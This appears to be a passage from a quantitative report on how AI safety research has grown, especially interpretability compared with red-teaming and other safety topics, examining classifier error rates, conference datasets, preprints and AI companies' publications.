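The correction works only if the error rates apply to the corpus in question, and none of the four studies in the scope table reports such rates.

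ETO comes closest, with a recall of 79.8% and an implied specificity of about 87%. But these rates come from its unrepresentative validation set, and putting them into the formula with a measured share of 3.1% gives a true share of −15%, which is impossible. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate in the full corpus, which nobody has published:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share, from a measured 3.1% |
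|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 0.1% |

Recall may also differ in the full corpus. Some of the validation papers came from safety workshops and conferences, and these are probably easier to recognise than a safety paper in an engineering journal. If recall there is lower than 79.8%, every figure in the table except the last would rise noticeably.

Roytburg and Miller report both rates for their keyword filter, but these also give an impossible answer. Only about 12% of all papers matched any keyword, and the formula gives −60% with the test results for the safety keywords. They report how often the language model that made the final selection agreed with human readers, but not how many disagreements were false positives and how many were missed papers.

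Silva warns against using its human checks to estimate accuracy across the corpus, because they cover only papers on which two models disagreed. The paper also reports that the second model would have kept 12.5% of the corpus at the screening stage, compared with 12.1% for the study's own model. These similar figures suggest that the choice of model had little effect on the share kept, but the two models could make the same errors. The Tracker reports no error rates.

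A simpler correction avoids specificity. The correctly labelled papers are both m × precision and p × recall, so:

true share = measured share × precision / recall

In the example, 2.58% × 0.62 / 0.80 again gives 2%. Precision has to come from a random sample of the papers the method labelled as safety in the real corpus. For ETO, reading about 400 of its 56,000 safety articles would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Recall would still be difficult to estimate, because finding missed papers means searching a vast number of off-topic ones.

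### When error rates change

Using the same method throughout cancels errors out of a trend only partly when the error rates are constant, and can't be relied on to do so when they change. The table shows three invented cases, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% unless stated otherwise.

| Case | True share | Measured share | True growth factor | Measured growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
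| Error rates stay constant | 1% to 4% | 1.8% to 4.2% | 4 | 2.3 |
| Recall rises from 60% to 90% | 2% throughout | 2.2% to 2.8% | 1 | 1.3 |
| False-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% | 2% throughout | 2.1% to 3.1% | 1 | 1.5 |

Constant error rates understate growth in safety's share, because false positives add about one percentage point to the measured share in both years, and that is more than half of the first year's figure. If the error rates change between the two years, the measured share can grow even when the true share doesn't.

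The false-positive rate has probably changed even if the method's rules have not, because the papers it sorts can become easier or harder to classify. ETO reports that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, to more than 130,000 articles. Many of these probably mention harmful outputs or alignment in passing, which would make them easy to mistake for safety papers. Articles on AI in medicine grew by 213% over the same period, and most of them should be easy to reject. Together, these changes could have raised or lowered the false-positive rate.

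Recall could also have risen or fallen over time. A classifier trained in 2023 may miss safety papers that use newer terms, while a recent language model may recognise today's vocabulary better than that of 2019. To separate these changes from real growth, researchers would need to check a random sample of papers from each year by hand and correct each year's share using that year's error rates. A single sample pooled across all years would only give average error rates, which would not correct the trend.

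## How fast interpretability has grown compared with other safety topics

Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the leading conferences, both in the Tracker's data and in Silva's. The Tracker covers three machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and Silva covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. This table lists every topic with at least 100 papers in both datasets:

| Topic | Tracker: papers | Tracker: share of safety | Silva: papers | Silva: share of safety |
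|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | 761 | 35% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | 398 | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | 127 | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% | 422 | 19% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% | 113 | 5% |
| All other topics | 267 | 11% | 237 | 11% |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 100% | 2,182 | 100% |

Alignment training, such as RLHF, adjusts a model to behave as its developers or users want. Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and safeguards are filters and other defences against misuse.

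Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together account for 584 papers in the Tracker and 549 in Silva, or 25% of safety papers in each. The datasets' separate counts for the two topics differ a lot, but most of that difference is probably due to how they classify papers that fit both, such as a paper on a new jailbreak.

The gap for interpretability, 28% against 35%, is harder to explain. Silva includes three language conferences, where researchers have long used probes to study what models represent. Also, about 43% of the Tracker's safety papers are from 2026, after Silva's data end, so the Tracker's overall figure would be lower if interpretability's share has been falling.

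In both totals, each paper counts under one main topic, so a paper that uses a model's internal activations to detect jailbreaks might count under safeguards rather than interpretability. Silva also recorded the methods each paper used, and 37.6% of safety papers, or about 820, analysed model internals. That is not much more than the number of interpretability papers, so counting by main topic probably misses only a modest amount of this work.

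### Growth from 2020 to 2025

Silva gives yearly shares for groups of topics. Interpretability is in the group "interpretability and understanding". Of that group's 779 papers, 18 are on monitoring and the rest are on interpretability, so the group's trend is practically the same as interpretability's.

The group fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. There were 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so these percentages correspond to 19 and 417 papers. The rest of the table is arithmetic from those figures:

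| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth factor of the count | Share of all accepted papers | Growth factor of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 22 | 0.27% to 2.07% | 7.6 |
| All other safety topics | 15 | 865 | 58 | 0.22% to 4.29% | 20 |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 | 0.49% to 6.36% | 13 |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 | – | – |

Interpretability grew much faster than AI research overall at these conferences, but much more slowly than the rest of safety research. About one in 370 accepted papers was on interpretability in 2020, compared with about one in 48 in 2025.

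The starting figures are small, and Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. One way to allow for this is to treat the 2020 counts as partly luck, since a few more or fewer papers could easily have got through review. Interpretability's 19 papers in 2020 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 11 to 30 papers a year (a 95% interval for a Poisson process, the standard model for counts of independent events), so its growth factor could be anywhere from 14 to 36. The same calculation gives 35 to 103 for the other topics, which had only 15 papers in 2020.

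The comparison between interpretability and the other safety topics is a little firmer. The other topics grew 2.6 times as much, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 5.2. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

Measuring growth from 2021 to 2024 gives a better estimate than measuring it from 2020 alone, because the base includes more papers. Subtracting the 2020 and 2025 figures from the totals leaves 866 safety papers for 2021 to 2024, of which 343 (39.6%) were in the interpretability group, compared with 32.5% in 2025. From the average year in that period to 2025, interpretability grew by a factor of 4.9 and the other topics by a factor of 6.6. The other topics therefore grew 1.4 times as much as interpretability (interval 1.1 to 1.6), a much smaller gap than the 2020 figures suggest.

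None of these intervals accounts for labelling errors. This omission matters most for 2020, where Silva's confirmation gate removed about three-quarters of the papers that the first screen had classed as safety. If the gate was stricter with one topic than another, the split of 19 to 15 could be quite wrong.

### Which topics grew faster

Most of interpretability's lost share went to work on attacking and constraining language models. Silva combines three groups here. They contain red-teaming, adversarial robustness, alignment training, safeguards and most kinds of evaluation. Together they rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Silva also reports that agent foundations, the theoretical study of what ideal agents would do, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. In papers, the changes look like this:

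| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth factor of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and constraining models | 6 | about 770 | about 130 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 22 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Scalable oversight, multi-agent safety and governance | 3 | about 90 | about 30 |

The yearly number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, with six in 2020, 23 over the next four years and eight in 2025. Silva writes that the topic "almost disappeared", but that is true only of its share, which fell as the rest of the field grew.

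The table also shows that interpretability grew faster than the older safety topics. Apart from work on attacking and constraining models, the other safety topics grew from nine papers to about 95. That is a factor of roughly 11, half of interpretability's. Interpretability's share fell because work on attacking and constraining models, which had hardly any papers in 2020, grew even faster.

Silva attributes the change to the move towards large language models. Red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models to the public. This seems right, since a chatbot that millions of people use gives researchers a system to attack and defend. The counts are equally compatible with researchers leaving interpretability for these topics and with newcomers choosing them while the existing interpretability researchers carried on.

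### The conflict over 2020 to 2022

In the Tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, by contrast, interpretability already made up more than half of safety research in 2020, while all the topics that involve attacking or constraining models had six papers combined.

The two sources conflict less than they seem to, because the Tracker compares interpretability's growth with that of one topic, while Silva compares it with that of everything else. Interpretability could easily have grown faster than adversarial robustness but more slowly than alignment training and red-teaming. The sources do disagree about the starting point.

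One possible explanation is that the two studies cover different conferences. Both include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and both count 3,669 papers there in 2020, so they almost certainly cover the same papers from those three. Silva also includes 3,277 papers from AAAI and the language and ethics conferences. Perhaps most of the 19 interpretability papers came from these additional conferences.

We can test how far this goes, assuming that adversarial robustness led the Tracker's list in 2020 itself and not just over the three years together:

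1. Silva has at most six papers on adversarial robustness in 2020, from all conferences.
2. For robustness to lead at the three shared conferences on Silva's labels, at most five of the 19 interpretability papers could have appeared there.
3. At least 14 would then have appeared elsewhere.
4. That leaves at most 20 safety papers of any kind at the three conferences, but the Tracker found 26.

So the choice of conferences can't be the whole explanation. Even in the most favourable case, the two studies must have labelled at least six of the same papers differently.

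Moving a few papers from one topic to another could cause this kind of reversal, because the Tracker found only 105 safety papers at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, spread over as many as 17 topics. But luck in which papers were accepted would have affected both studies equally, because they covered the same papers at those conferences.

The scope rules are probably the main cause. Silva counts attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research rather than safety research, and image classifiers were the usual target of adversarial attacks in 2020. It counts interpretability papers as safety research even if they study a toy model. Both rules raise interpretability's share in the years before chatbots. The Tracker's public description gives no explicit rule for vision models, and the Tracker has more than twice as many adversarial robustness papers as Silva. It also includes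 papers in which safety is a minor concern, which Silva excludes.

Still, the Tracker can't have included very many papers on attacks on image classifiers. Adversarial examples were already widely studied, yet it labelled fewer than 1% of the papers from those years as safety research of any kind. But including only some of the papers on these attacks would be enough to put the topic first.

Silva's rules affect apparent growth rates as well as the 2020 ranking. As researchers switched from image classifiers to language models, their robustness work began to count as safety under those rules, which makes interpretability's growth look slower by comparison.

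Counting a small number of additional papers as safety research would reverse the result. Suppose we include papers on attacks against image classifiers, and the ten conferences accepted 30 of them in 2020 and 100 in 2025. The other safety topics then grow from 45 papers to 965, a factor of 21, which is slightly below interpretability's 22. Thirty papers is 0.4% of what the conferences accepted in 2020, and the true number of papers on these attacks was very likely higher. But a consistently broad definition would also add explainability papers to interpretability's count, so the result could go either way. Interpretability grew more slowly than other research on frontier safety, but there is no good evidence that it grew more slowly than safety research broadly defined.

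The Tracker's team has released its label for every paper, and Silva plans to do the same. Anyone with both files could find the 2020 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers that the two studies labelled differently. There can't be many of these, and reading them would settle the disagreement.

### Robustness, interpretability and reward learning before 2021

For the period before 2020, the best comparison between safety topics comes from CSET's 2022 study, which searched its Map of Science, a division of the research literature into clusters of papers linked by citations. CSET looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning in four steps:

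1. Staff drew up keywords for each area. The list for interpretability was interpretab*, explainab* and "transparency".
2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the keywords and at least half were AI papers. This left 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction. This left 13.
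4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster to estimate how much of it was relevant, and dropped any cluster below 40%. This left eight, with 15,197 papers.

The second step uses a low threshold because a cluster in which only one paper in 20 contains a keyword may still include many relevant papers. The later steps remove clusters without much relevant work.

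The last column of this table multiplies each cluster's size by CSET's estimate of its relevance, which has a margin of ten percentage points either way:

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |

(The estimate for reward learning is a range because CSET gives two different relevance figures for two of its clusters. For one of them, the figures are 81% and 56%.)

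The three areas also grew at different times. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, when the first of two well-known papers on adversarial examples appeared. They grew slowly from about 2015, then very quickly from about 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Reward learning grew less sharply because it was already producing papers steadily at the start, many of them from robotics. The three most cited works in its clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009.

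American researchers published the most in all three areas. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second and China was far behind, though China's output was much stronger in robustness. CSET suggests that the EU's data protection law, enacted in 2016, may have encouraged European work on interpretability because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

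These results fit the Tracker's account better than Silva's, since robustness was the largest area and nearly all of its biggest cluster was about adversarial examples. But CSET's idea of interpretability differs from Silva's. One of its two clusters is about extracting decision rules from neural networks, and the keywords cover explainability. CSET dropped a cluster of 548 papers on language processing, which it estimated to be 16% relevant and found especially hard to judge. That cluster included studies of how networks represent language, which Silva counts as interpretability.

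The ranking of topics by growth depends on how papers are assigned to each topic. In the 2020 keyword study by Juric and colleagues, interpretability and explainability together contributed more to growth than adversarial robustness did. That study used much looser matching than CSET, which counted papers only in clusters devoted to the subject. Interpretability work is more scattered across applied research than work on adversarial examples, so a clustering method will tend to find less of it.

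The CSET series can't simply be continued to the present, because a major update to the Map of Science in August 2021 rearranged the clusters. CSET lists the closest new match for each old cluster, but the two don't contain exactly the same papers.

### Adversarial machine learning since 2019

More recent data on one part of robustness come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, whose Research Almanac has a page on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The table puts its growth figures beside those for AI safety and for AI research as a whole, from the same six years:

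| Authors from | Articles on adversarial machine learning | Growth | Growth in AI safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 365% | 119% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 66% | 35% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 1,481% | 212% |

American output fell by 9% and Germany's by 13%. The other eight of the ten largest producers all published more, with growth ranging from 12% in Japan to 395% in India. China's output doubled, and it published 27% of the articles over the whole period, compared with 18% for the United States.

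Some of the American decline may be due to the newest articles reaching the database late. But American AI research as a whole grew by 35% in the same database, so this delay can't explain the whole decline unless articles on attacks arrive later than other AI articles.

In all three countries, adversarial machine learning grew much more slowly than AI safety. The ratio of its articles to safety articles fell by almost half in the United States, more than half in China and about two-thirds in India. This supports the view that robustness led early and other topics have since outgrown it. Some of the relative decline may reflect a change in vocabulary. Someone who wrote about "adversarial examples" in 2019 might now write about "jailbreaks" or "prompt injection", and a classifier trained to recognise adversarial machine learning could miss the newer work.

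The country percentages imply a world total of about 33,000 articles, compared with about 56,000 on AI safety. The Almanac has no such count for interpretability.

### Mechanistic interpretability as a topic of its own

The figures so far cover interpretability as a whole. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked mechanistic interpretability separately in 80,814 papers from ACL, CVPR (a computer vision conference), ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2025.

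The program KeyBERT represents a paper's text and each candidate phrase as vectors, then picks the phrases whose vectors are most similar to the text's. Variants such as "LLM" and "large language models" were then merged into one label. This method is more selective than an ordinary phrase search, since a passing mention of mechanistic interpretability should rarely be enough for a paper to count, but it still depends on the paper using the term.

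This table sets their results beside Silva's safety counts:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 7.7 |
| All safety papers (Silva) | 160 | 580 | 1,282 | 8.0 |
| All papers in Khanbayov and Kurban's corpus | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.6 |

Mechanistic interpretability grew by almost exactly the same factor as safety research over the two years, but the timing differed. In 2024 it doubled while safety papers more than tripled, and in 2025 it grew 3.7-fold while safety papers only doubled. The close match is partly luck, because the conferences in the two studies only partly overlap and a growth factor that starts from 13 papers is imprecise.

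A hundred papers is about a quarter of the 417 interpretability papers that Silva found in 2025. The rest presumably study the inside of models under other names or mention the term less prominently. Some of the 2025 jump could also be relabelling, which Khanbayov and Kurban do not separate from new work.

The broader label "interpretability" grew 4.4-fold from 2022 to its peak in the following three years, slower than the narrower term and far slower than safety research, which grew about 15-fold from 2022 to 2025 in the Tracker's data. This gives Silva's finding some independent support, though the broader label also covers explainability and models simple enough to read directly.

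*A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a longer series, from arXiv. Its search combines mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. It leaves out the word "interpretability" on its own because that matched papers from almost all of machine learning. The count rose 19-fold, from about 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025, which is close to the 22-fold rise in Silva's conference data. Some of the early papers may have used sparse autoencoders for purposes other than interpretability, in which case the true growth was faster.

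### The forecast for 2027

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They reason that companies and public bodies will use large models for medicine, law and national security, and will increasingly need to understand why a model gave a particular answer.

The topic also passed a test that they designed to spot subjects about to surge. A topic passes if it meets four conditions:

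- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

The thresholds were set using data up to 2021, then tested on 223 topics in 2022 by checking which had at least tripled by 2025. The test picked out 71 topics, of which 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. In all, 30 topics tripled, so recall was 63%. Picking topics at random would have given a precision of 13.5%.

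The test is therefore about twice as good as guessing, but nearly three-quarters of the topics it picked never tripled. Federated learning and contrastive learning, for example, were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. The test also missed interpretability, because that label was too old to meet the first condition.

The low end of the forecast, 300 papers, is triple the starting count of 100. Based on the test's past results, a topic that passes has roughly a one in four chance of tripling within three years, and the forecast covers only two. Mechanistic interpretability may have better odds than the average candidate, since it had just grown 3.7-fold and was on the shorter list of strong candidates. But eight of the ten topics on that list had grown faster. Reasoning, the largest, went from 47 papers to 216 in a single year.

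On the other hand, the forecast requires growth of only 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold a year, well below the latest rate. The conferences are growing too. If they keep growing as they did in 2025, they will accept about 37,000 papers in 2027, so reaching 300 papers would require only a modest increase in the topic's share, from 0.5% in 2025 to 0.8%. The forecast is best read as a plausible guess whose accuracy hasn't been measured, since the 27% applies to the test and not to predictions of a topic's paper count.

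### Subject areas chosen by authors

All of these counts rely on a program or a researcher to decide what a paper is about. At conferences such as ICLR and ICML, authors also choose a primary subject area when they submit a paper, mainly so that the organisers can find suitable reviewers. The share of accepted ICLR papers in the interpretability area each year would give a trend that doesn't depend on any classifier or keyword list.

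The Hugging Face list of accepted ICML 2026 papers gives each paper's title, abstract, keywords and primary area, with 84 different areas in all. Counting the papers by primary area would take a few minutes, and the counts could be used to check the Tracker's labels for the same papers.

ICLR's rejected papers are also public, so interpretability's share can be measured among all submissions as well as among accepted papers. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 19,809 submissions and 5,343 acceptances, a rate of 27%. A rising share of accepted papers could mean that researchers are writing more about interpretability or that reviewers have become more willing to accept it, and the share of submissions would show which.

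Subject areas have their own problems:

- An author can choose only one, so a paper on the circuits of a language model might go under language models instead.
- Some authors pick the area where they expect the friendliest reviewers.
- Conferences revise their lists, and a new or renamed area can produce a sudden jump.
- An area may combine interpretability with explainability, or safety with fairness and privacy.

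The last problem is the most serious for comparing interpretability with other safety topics, because the authors' labels would depend on how the organisers had divided the areas. But over years when the list stays the same, a rise or fall in the interpretability area would be hard to attribute to the method. If that area grew more slowly than the one that includes safety, that would support Silva's result without relying on the rule about image classifiers.

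## Who writes the counted papers, and what research the counts leave out

A paper's topic is a poor guide to who wrote or funded it. The AI Safety Research Tracker's team therefore ran a second analysis, searching the full text of its safety papers for links to organisations that do or fund safety research.

### Safety organisations and funders

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the procedure:

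1. The team drew up a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders.
2. A program searched for those names on each paper's first page, where authors give their affiliations, and in the opening part of the acknowledgements.
3. A language model read each match and decided whether it was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention.
4. The model then picked a primary organisation, the one that seemed to have led the work.

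The search covered about 2,300 papers, and about 600 of them (26%) had a confirmed link. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48). Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42.

This ranking depends heavily on the rules for picking a primary organisation. A company counts as primary only if its own authors lead the paper, but a training programme counts even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The model also applied the rules loosely to non-corporate organisations, crediting Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. Counting every affiliation puts the companies first, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

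Fractional counting is a compromise between counting by affiliation and counting by leadership. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. A university-led paper with one DeepMind author out of ten would add 1 to DeepMind's total by affiliation, 0 by leadership and 0.1 by fractions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used fractional counting to compare five AI companies with six American universities.

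Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, far more than any other funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

### Growth inside and outside the safety field

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. The post calls the decline in this share slight, but its own figures suggest a steep one. Subtracting the first and last years from the totals gives the middle column of this table:

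| | 2019 | 2020–2025 | 2026 (no NeurIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers searched | 9 | about 1,320 | 954 |
| Papers with a link | 5 | about 445 | 150 |
| Share with a link | 56% | about 34% | 16% |

The drop from 34% to 16% doesn't depend on the tiny 2019 sample. Compared with the average year from 2020 to 2025, the number of linked papers doubled in 2026, while the number without a link grew 5.5-fold.

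The team calls its figures a lower bound, because the search can miss organisations that are not on its list or appear late in a paper. It estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The true share could have stayed at 34% only if the search had missed more than half of the linked papers in 2026.

Some of the drop could still be an artefact. A list of organisations goes out of date as new groups appear and old ones change names, so it may work less well for recent papers. The team also had trouble retrieving final versions of ICML 2026 papers, and earlier drafts don't always include acknowledgements.

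If the decline is mostly real, the number of safety papers is a poor measure of the dedicated safety field. The total grew more than fourfold from the 2020 to 2025 yearly average to 2026, while the number of linked papers only doubled. The total is a better measure of how much the wider machine learning community works on safety topics.

Even the linked papers are only a rough guide to the dedicated field. Google DeepMind and Mila do much research unrelated to safety, while a university researcher who has spent a decade on alignment would not count without a listed affiliation or funder.

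The Tracker's team concludes that people who want to help the field should now care more about the quality and relevance of research than about the number of papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another database, whose creator is much harsher and believes that most of the papers in it are not substantive and exist to advance academic careers. The creator formed this impression while building the database, and the post offers no measurement to support it.

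The Tracker's post does not break the links down by topic, but its public data could show whether interpretability relies more on safety organisations than red-teaming does.

### Workshops and preprints

The Tracker's data and Silva's both leave out papers that appear only at workshops. These are smaller meetings on a single subject that conferences host, usually just before or after the main programme. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and chose 44.

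Interpretability has several workshops. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes the 2026 ICML meeting as the third, after one at ICML 2024 and another at NeurIPS 2025 that drew over 600 people. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, lists 28 full papers for 2025.

Adding workshop papers directly to the conference totals would count some papers twice. According to the organisers' newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the workshop is non-archival, so presenting there does not count as formal publication. The workshop invites papers that ICML has already accepted, papers under review at NeurIPS, and unpublished work. Anyone who includes workshops in a count therefore has to remove duplicates first, and even then some of the papers missing from one year's conference data will appear in a later year's.

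Preprints are a larger gap, and the database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives some idea of how large. The database's creator first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. Later additions brought the database to close to 4,000 papers.

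The Tracker found 2,319 safety papers from 2020 onwards. Even if the database included all of them, about 1,700 of its papers would be missing from the Tracker. The two projects define safety differently, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. The citation method is also biased towards papers that resemble the first 350 and those that cite the same literature.

### Research posts and forums

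Some of the best-known interpretability work has never been published at a conference. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long illustrated articles on its own site, Transformer Circuits, along with monthly updates on smaller results. In one of these articles, Templeton and colleagues (2024) identified features inside one of the company's language models that correspond to concepts such as deception, unsafe code and power-seeking. They could change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down.

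Commenters on the database post pointed out that the database lacked some of this work. Its creator replied that most Transformer Circuits articles also had arXiv versions, which the search had found, but the search had missed two. A former member of the Anthropic team said the web pages contain many extra results and the monthly updates are valuable too. The database also had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published early work on the features and circuits of image models.

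Other safety topics have an even larger unpublished literature. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and only 707 alignment papers from arXiv. A post can be a few paragraphs of speculation, so it is not equivalent to a paper. But according to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey regarded the forum as their main platform for sharing research.

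Kirchner and colleagues grouped the literature by similarity into five clusters and found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), in its summary of the clusters, places interpretability in "tool alignment", together with work on language models and other systems that do not act as agents. Interpretability is therefore on the applied side, which is more likely to reach arXiv.

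Agent foundations is nearly absent from recent conferences, but the subject may not have declined, because researchers post this sort of theoretical work on the forum.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish on their own websites as well as on arXiv and at conferences. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, searched the first two places for safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and gave each one a single category:

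| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and unlearning | 10 | 13% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety and control | 0 | 0% |

(The text gives 17 as the number of interpretability papers in one place, where it attributes 12 of them to Anthropic. The 19 in the table is the figure that fits the total of 80.)

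The study counted so few papers that a few omissions could change the shares noticeably. Arthur Conmy, lead author of the ACDC paper, checked the data for the area he knew best. He commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. At most seven of the 19 interpretability papers came from companies other than Anthropic. If all seven were DeepMind's and the study missed another seven, interpretability's share would rise from 24% to 30%, assuming the other categories were complete.

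In a more recent and much larger count, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. These made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Both figures are well above safety's share of conference papers, partly because the total includes only papers on generative AI and partly because the definition of safety covers reliability and policy.

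Strauss and colleagues found no papers attributed to Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of the sources of ETO's corpus. OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, so it may well contain some of Anthropic's work without recording the company's name. It omits papers that exist only on a company's website, so they had to collect those separately. Even then, their only record of the 2022 OpenAI paper that made RLHF famous, which has about 13,000 citations, was an earlier version with no citation data.

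### Safety's share of company output

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure how much of three AI companies' published research is on safety. Finke used the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 posts from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023.

Gemini 3 Flash classified each title by assigning probabilities to safety, capabilities and other. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve of connected straight lines for each company to estimate the chance that something it published on a given date was about safety.

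The fitted share fell for Anthropic, rose for OpenAI and rose slightly for DeepMind. Finke describes the decline as very robust and suggests that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is based mostly on its output from around 2023.

This conclusion seems too strong for the data. OpenAI's posts average about six a year, and Finke notes that the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do. A title is also weak evidence of what a piece of research is about. Finke's own main doubt is that the study treats every item as equal, although a front-page blog post and an entry in a paper index are very different. Anthropic's share could also have fallen because its product teams started writing more posts.

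A reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that the study did not search Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company publishes many safety posts. If more of its safety work appeared there over time, the shift alone could produce a downward trend. Finke agreed that a second version should include the site.

Another commenter argued that the question can't be answered from public sources, because AI companies publish little of the research that improves their best models. Finke had expected successful results to become public after about six months, but the commenter said companies rarely share them. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its share.

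The objection is serious. A company might complete 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects every year. If it publishes 15 of each, safety makes up 50% of its published output. If it then becomes more secretive and publishes only five capabilities projects, safety's share rises to 75%, although its research has not changed. OpenAI's apparent improvement could have arisen this way. The study measures what companies choose to publish, and Finke similarly describes it as an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to the quantity of interest.

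### Whether the omissions favour interpretability

Interpretability makes up 28% of the Tracker's safety papers. The Tracker's omissions inflate that share only if interpretability makes up less than 28% of the missing work. There is no complete list of that work, but evidence on where researchers publish gives some idea of how much of it is interpretability.

Much of the evidence suggests that conferences favour interpretability. Delaney and colleagues observe that the subject suits universities, because researchers can make progress without the largest models and write up the results as papers. They also see relatively few problems with publishing mechanistic interpretability research, whereas a paper on defending a model against attacks may help attackers. Robustness research may therefore be more common inside companies than the published record suggests.

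Paper counts may also leave out work on safeguards. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although companies use these methods widely. Engineers who build a filter for a commercial chatbot have little reason to write a conference paper about it and good reason to keep the details private.

Conference counts also leave out interpretability work published in Transformer Circuits, Distill and workshops. There would have to be a great deal of this work to outweigh the missing theoretical posts on the Alignment Forum and the unpublished work on robustness and safeguards. As a partial check, interpretability made up 24% of the company papers, or perhaps 30% after Conmy's correction, compared with almost 40% of Silva's safety papers from 2021 to 2024. The comparison is rough because Delaney and colleagues counted only mechanistic interpretability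 and used different categories for everything else.

Conference counts probably overstate interpretability's share of safety research, but not by enough to change its place among the largest topics. It would take about 1,900 missing papers, only 10% of them on interpretability, to lower the topic's share in the Tracker's data from 28% to 20%.

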